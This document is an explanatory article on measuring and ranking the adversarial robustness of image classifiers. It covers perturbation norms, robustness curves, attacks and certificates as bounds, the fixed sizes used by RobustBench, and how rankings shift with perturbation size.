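# Measuring and ranking the robustness of classifiers across perturbation sizes

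## Adversarial perturbations and how their size is measured

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input to make it fail. The subject grew out of the discovery that neural networks can label photographs nearly as well as people do, yet mislabel the same photographs after changes too faint for a person to see. Researchers have since trained many classifiers to resist such changes, but which one resists best depends on how large a change the adversary may make. One classifier may label more images correctly than another under very small changes, but fewer under somewhat larger ones. Ranking them therefore requires choosing a size or a rule for combining sizes.

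### Classifiers and perturbations

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For images, the input is a list of numbers, one per pixel in a grey picture and three per pixel in a colour one, usually scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A neural network uses these numbers to compute a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie, and crossing it changes the output label. An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an input x that makes the classifier assign a wrong label to x + δ, but is small enough that the correct label y stays the same.

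The standard illustration, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They altered a picture of a panda so that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled it a gibbon, although to a human eye the picture looked unchanged. They shifted each number in the picture by 0.007 in whichever direction would increase the network's loss, the measure of error that training drives down. In GoogLeNet's units, 0.007 is the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

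Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with arithmetic. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. If every input moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the score moves by ε × m × n. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the score moves by 10.5, although each input moves by only 0.007. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because most of its effects cancel. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that for linear classifiers the random noise needed to change a label is larger than the adversarial change needed by a factor proportional to √n, so a classifier can tolerate random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

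### Four measures of size

To call a perturbation small, one needs a way of measuring it. The usual choice is a norm, which turns a list of changes into a single number. For p of at least 1 the general formula is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the ℓp norm is the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1), and with p = 2 it is their Euclidean length (ℓ2). As p grows without limit, the norm approaches the largest absolute change (ℓ∞). ℓ0 counts the pixels that differ. It is not strictly a norm, but the literature treats it as one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a colour pixel once however many of its three colour channels have changed.

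A toy problem from Fawzi and colleagues shows how the four differ. Each image is a two-by-two square of pixels, and the task is to tell a vertical line from a horizontal one. One image has a bright left column (1.05, 1.05) and a dark right column (0.05, 0.05); brightness values in this problem can slightly exceed 1. An adversary might move half a unit of brightness from the lower left pixel to the upper right one, or darken all four pixels by 0.05.

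| Change to the four pixels | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| (−0.05, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The uniform darkening is the larger change under the ℓ0 norm but much smaller under the other three. So regardless of the classifier, the choice of norm can change which of two perturbations counts as bigger.

The choice of norm also determines what a given perturbation size means. In d dimensions, the ℓ2 norm of a change is at least as large as its ℓ∞ norm and can be up to √d times as large. For example, changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. An ε of 0.1 is therefore meaningless unless the norm is specified, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly includes both the norm and the radius in its definition of an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner concede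 that none of the four norms matches human perception perfectly, but they used three of them, mainly because earlier work had.

### Minimum distance and robust accuracy

Fawzi and colleagues chose their toy problem because two quite different classifiers label every image in it correctly. Every pixel is slightly brighter in the vertical images than in the horizontal ones, so a linear classifier can succeed by adding up the brightness. A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line instead. The uniform darkening, with an ℓ2 length of 0.1, is enough to bring an image to the linear classifier's decision boundary. For the quadratic classifier, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is the other one in the table, with a length of 0.707.

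These lengths are minimum distances. An input's minimum distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong on it, or zero if the classifier is already wrong. (An input exactly on the boundary counts as wrong.) For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the ℓ2 distance of a correctly labelled input x is |w·x + b| divided by the Euclidean length of w, and the ℓ∞ distance is |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The brightness classifier gives the image a score of 0.1 and has four weights of ½, so the ℓ2 distance is 0.1/1 = 0.1 and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1/2 = 0.05, as in the table.

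Fawzi and colleagues measure the smallest change that switches the label, even if the original label was wrong. Under that definition, a classifier that labels every image a panda is perfectly robust, because no change switches its label. Setting the distance to zero for misclassified images fixes this, since the classifier then scores zero on every image that isn't a panda.

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose minimum distance is greater than ε. For example, five inputs might have minimum distances of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.30. The classifier already mislabels the first, so its clean accuracy, which is robust accuracy at ε = 0, is 80%. Robust accuracy is still 80% at ε = 0.01, then drops to 60% at 0.03, 40% at 0.05 and 20% at 0.2. It reaches 0% at 0.30 because the adversary may use perturbations of size exactly ε. Plotting these values against ε gives the robustness curve,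 which can only stay level or drop as ε grows. The five distances determine the whole curve, but robust accuracy at a single ε shows only how many of them are greater than that ε.

### Why attacks and certificates can only bracket the answer

No known method computes these distances exactly in reasonable time for a large neural network. Such networks are usually built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Once we fix which units pass values on and which output zero, the network becomes a linear function, and finding the nearest mistake in ℓ1 or ℓ∞ is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ such patterns, too many to check one by one in a large network.

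Checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP. This result goes back to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early exact verifier. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the original proof and repaired them. They also showed that the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

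Approximating the minimum distance is also hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the minimum ℓ1 distance to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of units. For 10,000 units that factor is about nine. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extended hardness of approximation to a broader class of activation functions, showing that it is NP-hard to estimate the worst-case output to within a fixed error even for networks only six units wide, applied repeatedly.

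These are worst-case results, and a particular network might be easier, but exact methods have also been slow in practice. Weng and colleagues noted that early verifiers could take a few hours on one input to a network with 300 hidden units. Verifiers have improved a great deal since, but De Palma (2026) reports in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that they still fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time.

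Researchers can bound the minimum distance from above and below. An attack is a search for a perturbation that causes a mistake. If it finds one of size 0.06, the minimum distance is at most 0.06. A failed attack proves nothing about the minimum distance, since a better search might have succeeded. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to some size changes the prediction, so on a correctly labelled input the minimum distance is at least that size. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) likewise describes attacks and certificates as upper and lower bounds on an input's robustness radius.

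Interval bound propagation can produce a certificate with little computation. It replaces each pixel value with the interval from ε below it to ε above it, then carries these intervals through the network layer by layer to get a range for each final score. If the lowest possible score for the correct label exceeds the highest possible score for every other label, the input is safe at ε. The ranges also include combinations of scores that no actual input produces, so the method often fails to certify inputs that are safe.

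Suppose an attack and a certification method had both been at work on the five inputs above, with these (again invented) results:

| Input | True minimum distance | Smallest perturbation the attack found | Size certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

At ε = 0.05, the attack succeeds on inputs 1 and 2 and fails on the other three, which gives an estimated robust accuracy of 60%. The certificates cover only input 5, which gives 20%. The true robust accuracy, 40%, lies between the two estimates because attacks can only overestimate it and certificates can only underestimate it.

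Attacks can greatly overestimate robustness, and certificates can greatly underestimate it. In *RobustBench* (2021), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran their standard battery of four attacks on one model and got a robust accuracy of 18.50%. When they reran one of those attacks on the same model with 30 random starts instead of one, the figure dropped to 7.40%. Weng and colleagues compared their fast certificates with exact distances on small networks and found the certified sizes too small by a factor of two to three. Comparing an attack-based figure for one classifier with a certified figure for another therefore reveals little about which is more robust.

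### Training against perturbations

Ordinary training chooses the network's weights θ to make the average loss L on the training data small. Adversarial training makes the average worst-case loss small instead:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum belongs to the adversary, who picks the most damaging perturbation within the limit. The outer minimum belongs to the trainer.

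In logistic regression, a linear model with labels y of +1 or −1, the inner problem has an exact solution. The ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the worst ℓ∞ perturbation shifts each input feature by ε, in a direction that depends on the label and the sign of the feature's weight. This reduces the margin y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, so the loss becomes log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

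Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers commonly use projected gradient descent (PGD) instead. PGD repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the loss, moving the result back to the nearest allowed point whenever the total change exceeds ε. It may not reach the true maximum, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound, often one from interval bound propagation. This makes the networks' robustness easier to prove but usually lowers their clean accuracy.

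Early results were encouraging, but less so than they appeared. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error under perturbations of size 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%. But their attack took a single gradient step, and attacks that take many small steps later proved stronger. The experiment therefore gives only an upper bound of 82.1% on robust accuracy at size 0.25.

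### The customary sizes

The objective contains a single ε, which researchers have to choose. For ℓ∞ perturbations, they have settled on a few values. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) lists 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The denominator is the number of steps in an 8-bit colour channel, and 8/255 is about 0.03. Melis and colleagues still use 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 8/255 as the target radius for certified training on CIFAR-10.

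There are few reasons for choosing particular perturbation sizes. Risse and colleagues knew of none in the literature. Croce and colleagues took 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) from earlier work, but they do give a reason, which is that the true label should stay the same throughout the allowed region. That sets a sensible upper limit but doesn't determine a specific size, because if the condition holds at 8/255, it also holds at 7/255 and 2/255.

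Early papers tried to derive a threshold, but the field did not adopt their results. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than the precision of the image file, which gives 1/255. For MNIST they allowed changes of up to 0.25 in either direction, because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper. Fawzi and colleagues set the threshold at one tenth of the average ℓ2 distance from a training image to the nearest one of the opposite class. They admitted that all such choices are proxies for whether a person would notice the change or name a different class. The divisor of ten is a convention, but their threshold changes with the data, unlike 8/255.

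## Robust accuracy at one size and across all sizes

Most researchers report robust accuracy at a customary perturbation size, such as 8/255, so that their results can be compared with other published results, though there is no principled reason to choose that size over any other. Others plot robust accuracy at every size, because classifiers may rank differently at 4/255 than at 8/255.

### The robustness curve

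Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, gave the robustness curve its name and a formal definition. Let inputs x and labels y come from a distribution P, let f be the classifier and let n be a norm. For every ε of at least zero, they define

r(ε) = P( there is an x′ with n(x − x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y ).

The robust error r(ε) is the probability that the classifier gets a randomly drawn input wrong, either unchanged or after some change of size at most ε. It equals the ordinary error rate at ε = 0 and never decreases as ε grows. Robust accuracy is 1 − r(ε). This definition measures the size of a change with a norm, but Risse and colleagues allow any distance function. In practice, researchers estimate r(ε) as the share of test inputs that the classifier gets wrong, either unchanged or after such a change.

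Equivalently, r(ε) is the probability that an input's minimum distance is at most ε, so the curve is the cumulative distribution function of the minimum distance. Two common summaries each describe a single point on it. Robust error at 8/255 is the curve's height at that size, and the median minimum distance is the size at which the height reaches 50%.

Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which replaces f(x′) ≠ y with f(x′) ≠ f(x). Like the distances that Fawzi and colleagues measured, this curve ignores whether the classifier labeled x correctly, so a ranking by robustness needs the definition that uses f(x′) ≠ y.

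They were motivated partly by theoretical papers, which tended to analyse a model at one perturbation size, usually one at which it did badly. They redrew an example by Tsipras and colleagues (2019) as a curve. In the example, each label is +1 or −1. The first feature of the input equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. Each of the d other features equals a small number η times the label, plus random noise with standard deviation 1. One classifier uses only the first feature, and another averages all the others.

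For example, with p = 0.9, d = 100 and η = 0.3, the single-feature classifier has 90% accuracy at every ℓ∞ perturbation size below 1, and its accuracy drops to zero at size 1. For the other classifier, the average of the 100 features, multiplied by the label, has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An adversary who can move every feature by ε lowers that average by ε, so robust accuracy is Φ((0.3 − ε)/0.1), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

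| ℓ∞ size | Averaging classifier | Single-feature classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 50.0% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 90% |

The two classifiers' robust accuracy curves cross at a perturbation size near 0.17. At size 0.1, the averaging classifier is better by almost eight points. It is nearly useless at sizes of 2η (here 0.6) and above, the range Tsipras and colleagues concentrated on.

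### Earlier curves in security research

Researchers plotted classifiers' performance against the strength of an attack before the practice had its name. Biggio, Fumera and Roli's *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which went online in 2017, set out a framework for estimating how badly an attack would degrade a classifier that is still being designed. The framework was already in use by 2013, when Biggio, Corona and colleagues applied it to programs that detect malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They simulated attackers with increasing knowledge of the detector and increasing freedom to alter a file, and found the detectors easy to evade. They wanted designers to see how each candidate performed under increasingly strong attacks before choosing one.

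Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call the resulting plot a security evaluation curve. Its horizontal axis is attack strength, which may be the size of a perturbation or the number of malicious examples that an attacker adds to the training data. The robustness curve is the special case in which attack strength is perturbation size and the adversary always finds the worst perturbation available.

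*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) applied such curves to deep networks on a large scale, with 15 attacks and 16 defended or ordinary models. It plotted accuracy against perturbation size, and separately against the number of steps or queries the attack could use. The plot against steps shows how much effort an attack needs. A model that fails after ten steps is easier to break than one that fails after a hundred, even if both end up with zero robust accuracy.

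Dong and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 models whose ranking changed with perturbation size. Both had been trained for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, one with PGD adversarial training and the other with TRADES, a variant that adds a separate penalty for predictions that change under perturbation. On clean images the PGD model was more accurate, with 87.3% against 84.9%. At 8/255, under an attack that closely resembles PGD, the TRADES model led with 56.8% against 48.3%. It still led at 0.05, but by 0.15 the PGD model was ahead again. The two accuracy curves therefore cross at least twice. The second crossing is less troubling, since 0.15 is nearly five times the size that either model was trained for. Dong and colleagues nonetheless concluded that comparisons at one setting cannot establish that a defence is superior, and they strongly advised researchers to make curves their main way of reporting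 results.

### The case for one common size

The case for a fixed size is mostly practical, and RobustBench makes it best. When Croce and colleagues launched the leaderboard, there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was hard to tell which defences worked. Researchers chose their own attacks, and weak attacks made their models look more robust than they were. The model whose robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after extra restarts was originally reported at 52.4%. If each team also chose its own perturbation size, readers could hardly compare their results.

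RobustBench removes these choices. It fixes the size at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For ImageNet, the ℓ∞ size is 4/255. Its standard evaluation uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for a user to tune. The maintainers run AutoAttack independently of the people who submit models. According to the RobustBench website, they also welcome attacks tailored to particular models, because they want the best known robust accuracy for each model.

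A fixed size also saves computation. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. Tracing a curve with AutoAttack means repeating this procedure at every size. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran it at ten sizes per model in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Risse and colleagues, who favour curves, admit that approximating them for large modern classifiers takes a lot of computation. The saving is smaller with minimum-norm attacks, because one distance per image is enough to draw the entire curve.

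Testing at a single size is also arguably fairer, because people usually train a robust model for a particular norm and size. Croce and colleagues test each model under the conditions it was trained for. They object to an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, partly because it tested models outside those conditions and used excessively large perturbations. A curve across sizes includes some that the model's designers never aimed at. But this argument only applies to models designed for a single size. Croce and colleagues mention one entry, by Ding and colleagues, that was meant to adapt its robustness to each input. They say readers should bear such goals in mind when comparing models, but these goals don't affect the ranking.

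RobustBench provides a consistent record of many models. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models on its four main leaderboards in July 2026. The 2021 RobustBench paper had 81 ℓ∞ and ℓ2 entries for CIFAR-10 and 20 ℓ∞ entries for the other two datasets.

| Leaderboard | Models | Mean robust accuracy | Leader's clean accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
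| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four top-ranked models use MeanSparse, a 2024 technique that makes an already trained network more robust by simplifying its internal features. None of the four lists includes anything newer than 2024, so RobustBench is now more useful as a historical record than as a guide to the latest methods.

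Each entry reports both clean and robust accuracy, which are two points on the model's curve. These two points can rank models differently. On the main CIFAR-10 list, the model with the highest clean accuracy is MixedNUTS, which blends a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Bunzel reports that its clean accuracy is 4.27 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.50%, or about 95.2%, compared with 93.6% for the leading MeanSparse model. MixedNUTS is more accurate at size zero and less accurate at 8/255, so the two curves cross somewhere in between, but the leaderboard doesn't show where.

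### Choosing the size can mean choosing the winner

Risse and colleagues looked at how 22 papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported robustness. Twelve gave results for only one perturbation size, five for two or more, and five for a wide range. Of the last five, three studied randomised smoothing, a method that averages a classifier's predictions over random noise and naturally yields a certified size for each input. A fourth derived a theoretical bound as a function of ε. The fifth, by Maini and colleagues, was the only paper to provide a full empirical curve without relying on randomisation. The sample is small, but it suggests that curves were still uncommon years after researchers began recommending them.

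To see whether this mattered, Risse and colleagues took five existing CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same small architecture, two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. They differed in how they had been trained:

- ordinary training, with no attention to robustness;
- adversarial training with PGD;
- certified training, by a method of Wong and Kolter;
- margin regularisation, which pushes decision boundaries away from the training inputs, combined with adversarial training;
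- universal margin regularisation, which does the same for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms at once, without adversarial training.

They attacked all five with PGD at three ℓ∞ sizes. Converted from the robust errors they published, the robust accuracies are:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Certified | 57% | 43% | 27% |
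| Margin + adversarial | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Universal margin | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training comes first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255, where only ordinary training does worse. Certified training rises from third to first over the same sizes. All three sizes are within the range that CIFAR-10 papers normally use, so an author could make adversarial training look best or second-worst by choosing which size to report, without the choice looking odd.

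Some changes of rank in the table are better supported than others. At 8/255, universal margin regularisation beats adversarial training by only one point, and a better attack might reverse that because attacks give only upper bounds on robust accuracy. A better attack is much less likely to reverse certified training's 19-point lead over adversarial training at the same size. The models were also weak by later standards: the best of them kept 27% accuracy at 8/255, while the leader on RobustBench keeps 75.28%. The table is good evidence that rankings can change within the customary range, but it doesn't show how often they do so among stronger models.

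### Two classifiers can swap places any number of times

Risse and colleagues also proved that there is no limit to how often two curves can cross. For any two finite sets of positive perturbation sizes with no size in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every size in the first set and the second is more robust at every size in the second set.

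The proof needs only points on a line. Both classifiers separate the two classes perfectly, but one has its boundary close to the class on the left, and the other has its boundary close to the class on the right. The points on the left then determine how the left boundary's robust accuracy falls, and those on the right determine how the right boundary's falls. Placing the points at suitable distances makes the two accuracies fall in turn.

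In a similar small example, the left boundary has higher robust accuracy at sizes 1 and 3, and the right boundary does at sizes 2 and 4. The boundaries are at −4 and +4. The left class has two points at −5.5 and two at −7.5, and the right class has one point at 4.5 and two at 6.5. The left boundary is therefore 1.5 from two points and 3.5 from two others, while the right boundary is 0.5 from one point and 2.5 from two others. All other distances are more than 8, too large to affect accuracy at these sizes.

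| Size | Points the left boundary keeps right | Points the right boundary keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 3 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 4 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The lead changes from each size to the next, and adding larger sizes would continue the pattern. So two papers could each report results at two sizes and still rank the classifiers in opposite orders, if one used sizes 1 and 3 and the other used sizes 2 and 4.

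This result shows what is possible with data built for the purpose, and measuring at a handful of sizes is still useful. Because robust accuracy never rises with ε, its value at any size between two measured sizes must lie between the two measured values. In the CIFAR-10 table, the certified model has 27% at 8/255, while the universal margin model has 26% at 4/255. The certified model's measured curve must therefore stay above the other one between those sizes, and no further measurements are needed to establish this. Where the two models' possible ranges overlap, as they do for the certified and adversarially trained models between 1/255 and 4/255, only a finer grid can locate the crossing.

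### A kink near the training size

A single classifier's curve can also change slope near the perturbation size used in training. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for four models, each trained on a different dataset with margin regularisation plus adversarial training for a stated ℓ∞ size. The slope changes at roughly 0.1 for the two models trained at that size, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). They did not report such a change for the models trained on traffic signs at 4/255 or on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

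They suggest the kink may be a sign of overfitting to the training size. A training method that only has to resist perturbations up to 0.1 can succeed by moving decision boundaries to just beyond 0.1 from the data. The model then scores well at 0.1, but many of its inputs may be vulnerable at 0.11. Robust accuracy at 0.1 is the same whether those boundaries lie at 0.101 or at 0.2, so testing only at the training size cannot reveal the difference.

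A kink in two of four models is weak evidence for a general tendency, and Risse and colleagues say only that the change in slope could be a sign of overfitting. Overfitting is still plausible, because adversarial training at a fixed ε does not directly reward robustness to larger perturbations. Testing a model at sizes slightly above its training size is an easy way to check for it.

### How far rankings move among recent models

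Scionis and colleagues repeated the comparison in July 2026 with 30 published models, taken from RobustBench and the original authors. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, 12 were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, four against ℓ2, two against ℓ0, one against ℓ1, and one against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together. All ten ImageNet models were trained against ℓ∞. The test set for each dataset was a fixed sample of 1,000 images.

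They then ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. One was RobustBench's reference size, 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. They took the other nine from percentiles of the distances at which their own attacks succeeded, which concentrates the tests at sizes where the models lose accuracy. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking somewhere in this range. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two.

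In one of the CIFAR-10 pairs, a model by Wang and colleagues, trained against ℓ∞, has a robust accuracy of 71.1% at the standard ℓ2 size of 0.5 and ranks fourth. The other model, which Maini and colleagues trained against three norms at once, has 58.9% and ranks sixteenth. At larger sizes, the second model has the higher robust accuracy.

On ImageNet, a model by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues has higher robust accuracy than one by Chen and Lee at 4/255 (53.9% against 45.2%), but lower robust accuracy at larger sizes. Scionis and colleagues describe this as the only ℓ∞ pair they observed that reverses beyond the reference size, but other pairs must reverse too, because four models score between these two at 4/255 and each must switch order with at least one of them.

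Counting places exaggerates some of the changes in ranking. At the ℓ2 reference size, seven of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies between 64.2% and 69.2%, so a change of five points can move a model five or six places. The top two ImageNet models at 4/255 differ by 0.1 points, which is one image in the sample of 1,000. The ℓ2 comparison also includes 15 models that were not trained against ℓ2 perturbations, and Croce and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of test. That objection applies less to the ImageNet result, because every model there was trained for the norm used in the test.

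The same data also give a reason to use the fixed size. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the setting of RobustBench's largest leaderboard, sorting the 20 models by robust accuracy at 8/255 gives almost the same order as sorting them by the area under the whole curve. Scionis and colleagues base their proposed Defense Optimality Index on this area. One model rises from third to first, two neighbours swap, and the rest of the order is unchanged apart from ties. The two orders differ much more under ℓ2, where a model that Jiang and colleagues trained against ℓ1 perturbations is fourteenth at the reference size and third by area.

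## Estimating a robustness curve with attacks and certificates

The exact robustness curve of a large network can't be computed, so researchers use attacks to estimate it from above and certificates to estimate it from below. A weak attack overestimates the robustness of some classifiers much more than others, so the choice of attack can change a ranking as easily as the choice of ε can.

### Repeating an attack at different sizes

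Many attacks, including PGD, take ε as given and search for a mistake within that limit. To get a whole curve from such an attack, Dong and colleagues used binary search to find the smallest ε at which it succeeded on each image. The estimated robust accuracy at any perturbation size is then the share of images whose smallest successful ε is larger than that size.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks, allows ten tries per image to find the smallest perturbation size ε at which an attack succeeds. For ℓ∞ perturbations the first try is at 1/255. The search doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one size that fails and one that succeeds, and then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest failure and the smallest success. Suppose an attack needs at least 5.3/255 to succeed on some image. It fails at 1/255, 2/255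 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255. The other six tries are at 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125 (all over 255), and the last of these is the smallest success. This is close to the true minimum, but the ten tries share a limit of 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network, so each try gets only about 200.

Binary search also assumes that an attack that succeeds at one perturbation size will succeed at every larger size. This is true of an ideal adversary, which could reuse the smaller perturbation, but may not be true of real attacks. The fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, moves every pixel as far as ε allows, so it can overshoot a narrow region where the network makes mistakes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found in *DeepFool* that on some datasets this method could not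 fool the network on every image, however large they made ε.

### Minimum-norm attacks

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake, rather than fixing ε in advance. One run per image gives the size of that perturbation, and the sizes across all images give the estimated robust accuracy at every ε.

DeepFool is an early example. Take a classifier with two labels that chooses between them by the sign of a function f. If f is linear, with weights w, the shortest ℓ2 route from x to the boundary is the perturbation

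r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

For a neural network, DeepFool approximates f as linear near the current point, using the gradient of f in place of w. It moves to where this approximation places the boundary, recomputes the gradient there, and repeats until the label changes. The points may converge to the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool lengthens the total perturbation by 2% at the end. With more than two labels, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each other label and moves towards the nearest boundary.

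For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ − 1, and start from the point (3, 3).

| Move | New point | f at the new point | Length of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | 8 | – |
| 1 | (1.667, 1.667) | 1.778 | 1.886 |
| 2 | (1.133, 1.133) | 0.284 | 0.754 |
| 3 | (1.008, 1.008) | 0.016 | 0.177 |

The points approach (1, 1), a boundary point 2.83 from the start, but another boundary point, (2.618, 0.382), is only 2.65 from the start. DeepFool overestimates the minimum distance by about 7% here, even before the final lengthening, because it moves straight toward the boundary and stops there.

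FMN, short for fast minimum-norm, keeps searching after it reaches the boundary. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, designed it for all four norms. Each iteration first adjusts a limit ε:

- Before the first mistake, FMN sets ε to a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much as DeepFool does.
- When the current perturbation causes a mistake, FMN shrinks ε by a small fraction, to see whether a smaller perturbation would do.
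- When an earlier perturbation caused a mistake but the current one doesn't, FMN enlarges ε by a small fraction.

FMN then changes the perturbation in the direction that most reduces the correct label's lead over its closest rival, and brings the result back within ε and the valid range of pixel values. The adjustments get smaller over the run, and FMN returns the smallest perturbation it found that caused a mistake. In effect, the search repeatedly crosses the decision boundary while moving along it towards points closer to the original input.

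In the example, FMN would still follow the diagonal from exactly (3, 3), because the gradient there points along it. If it started slightly off the diagonal, it could move towards the closer solution. This is one reason researchers restart attacks from several random points.

### How a weak attack reverses a ranking

An attack can raise one classifier's curve much more than another's, which can change their ranking. Dong and colleagues' results for two CIFAR-10 models, ADP and Convex, show this uneven effect. ADP combines three networks trained to make diverse predictions. Convex is a network with certified training for ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255. The basic iterative method (BIM), which is close to PGD, took 20 small steps in these tests, whereas the fast gradient sign method takes one.

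| Attack | ADP: accuracy at 8/255 | Convex: accuracy at 8/255 | ADP: median distance | Convex: median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 56.0% | 36.6% | 0.037 | 0.017 |
| BIM | 12.2% | 34.3% | 0.008 | 0.016 |

Under the one-step attack, ADP's accuracy is 19 points higher than Convex's, and its median distance is more than twice as large. Under BIM, ADP is 22 points less accurate than Convex and has half the median distance, because switching to this stronger attack lowers ADP's accuracy by 44 points and Convex's by only two. Even BIM overestimated ADP's robustness, since NATTACK, which uses no gradients, cut ADP's accuracy to 2.4% and Convex's to 33.1%.

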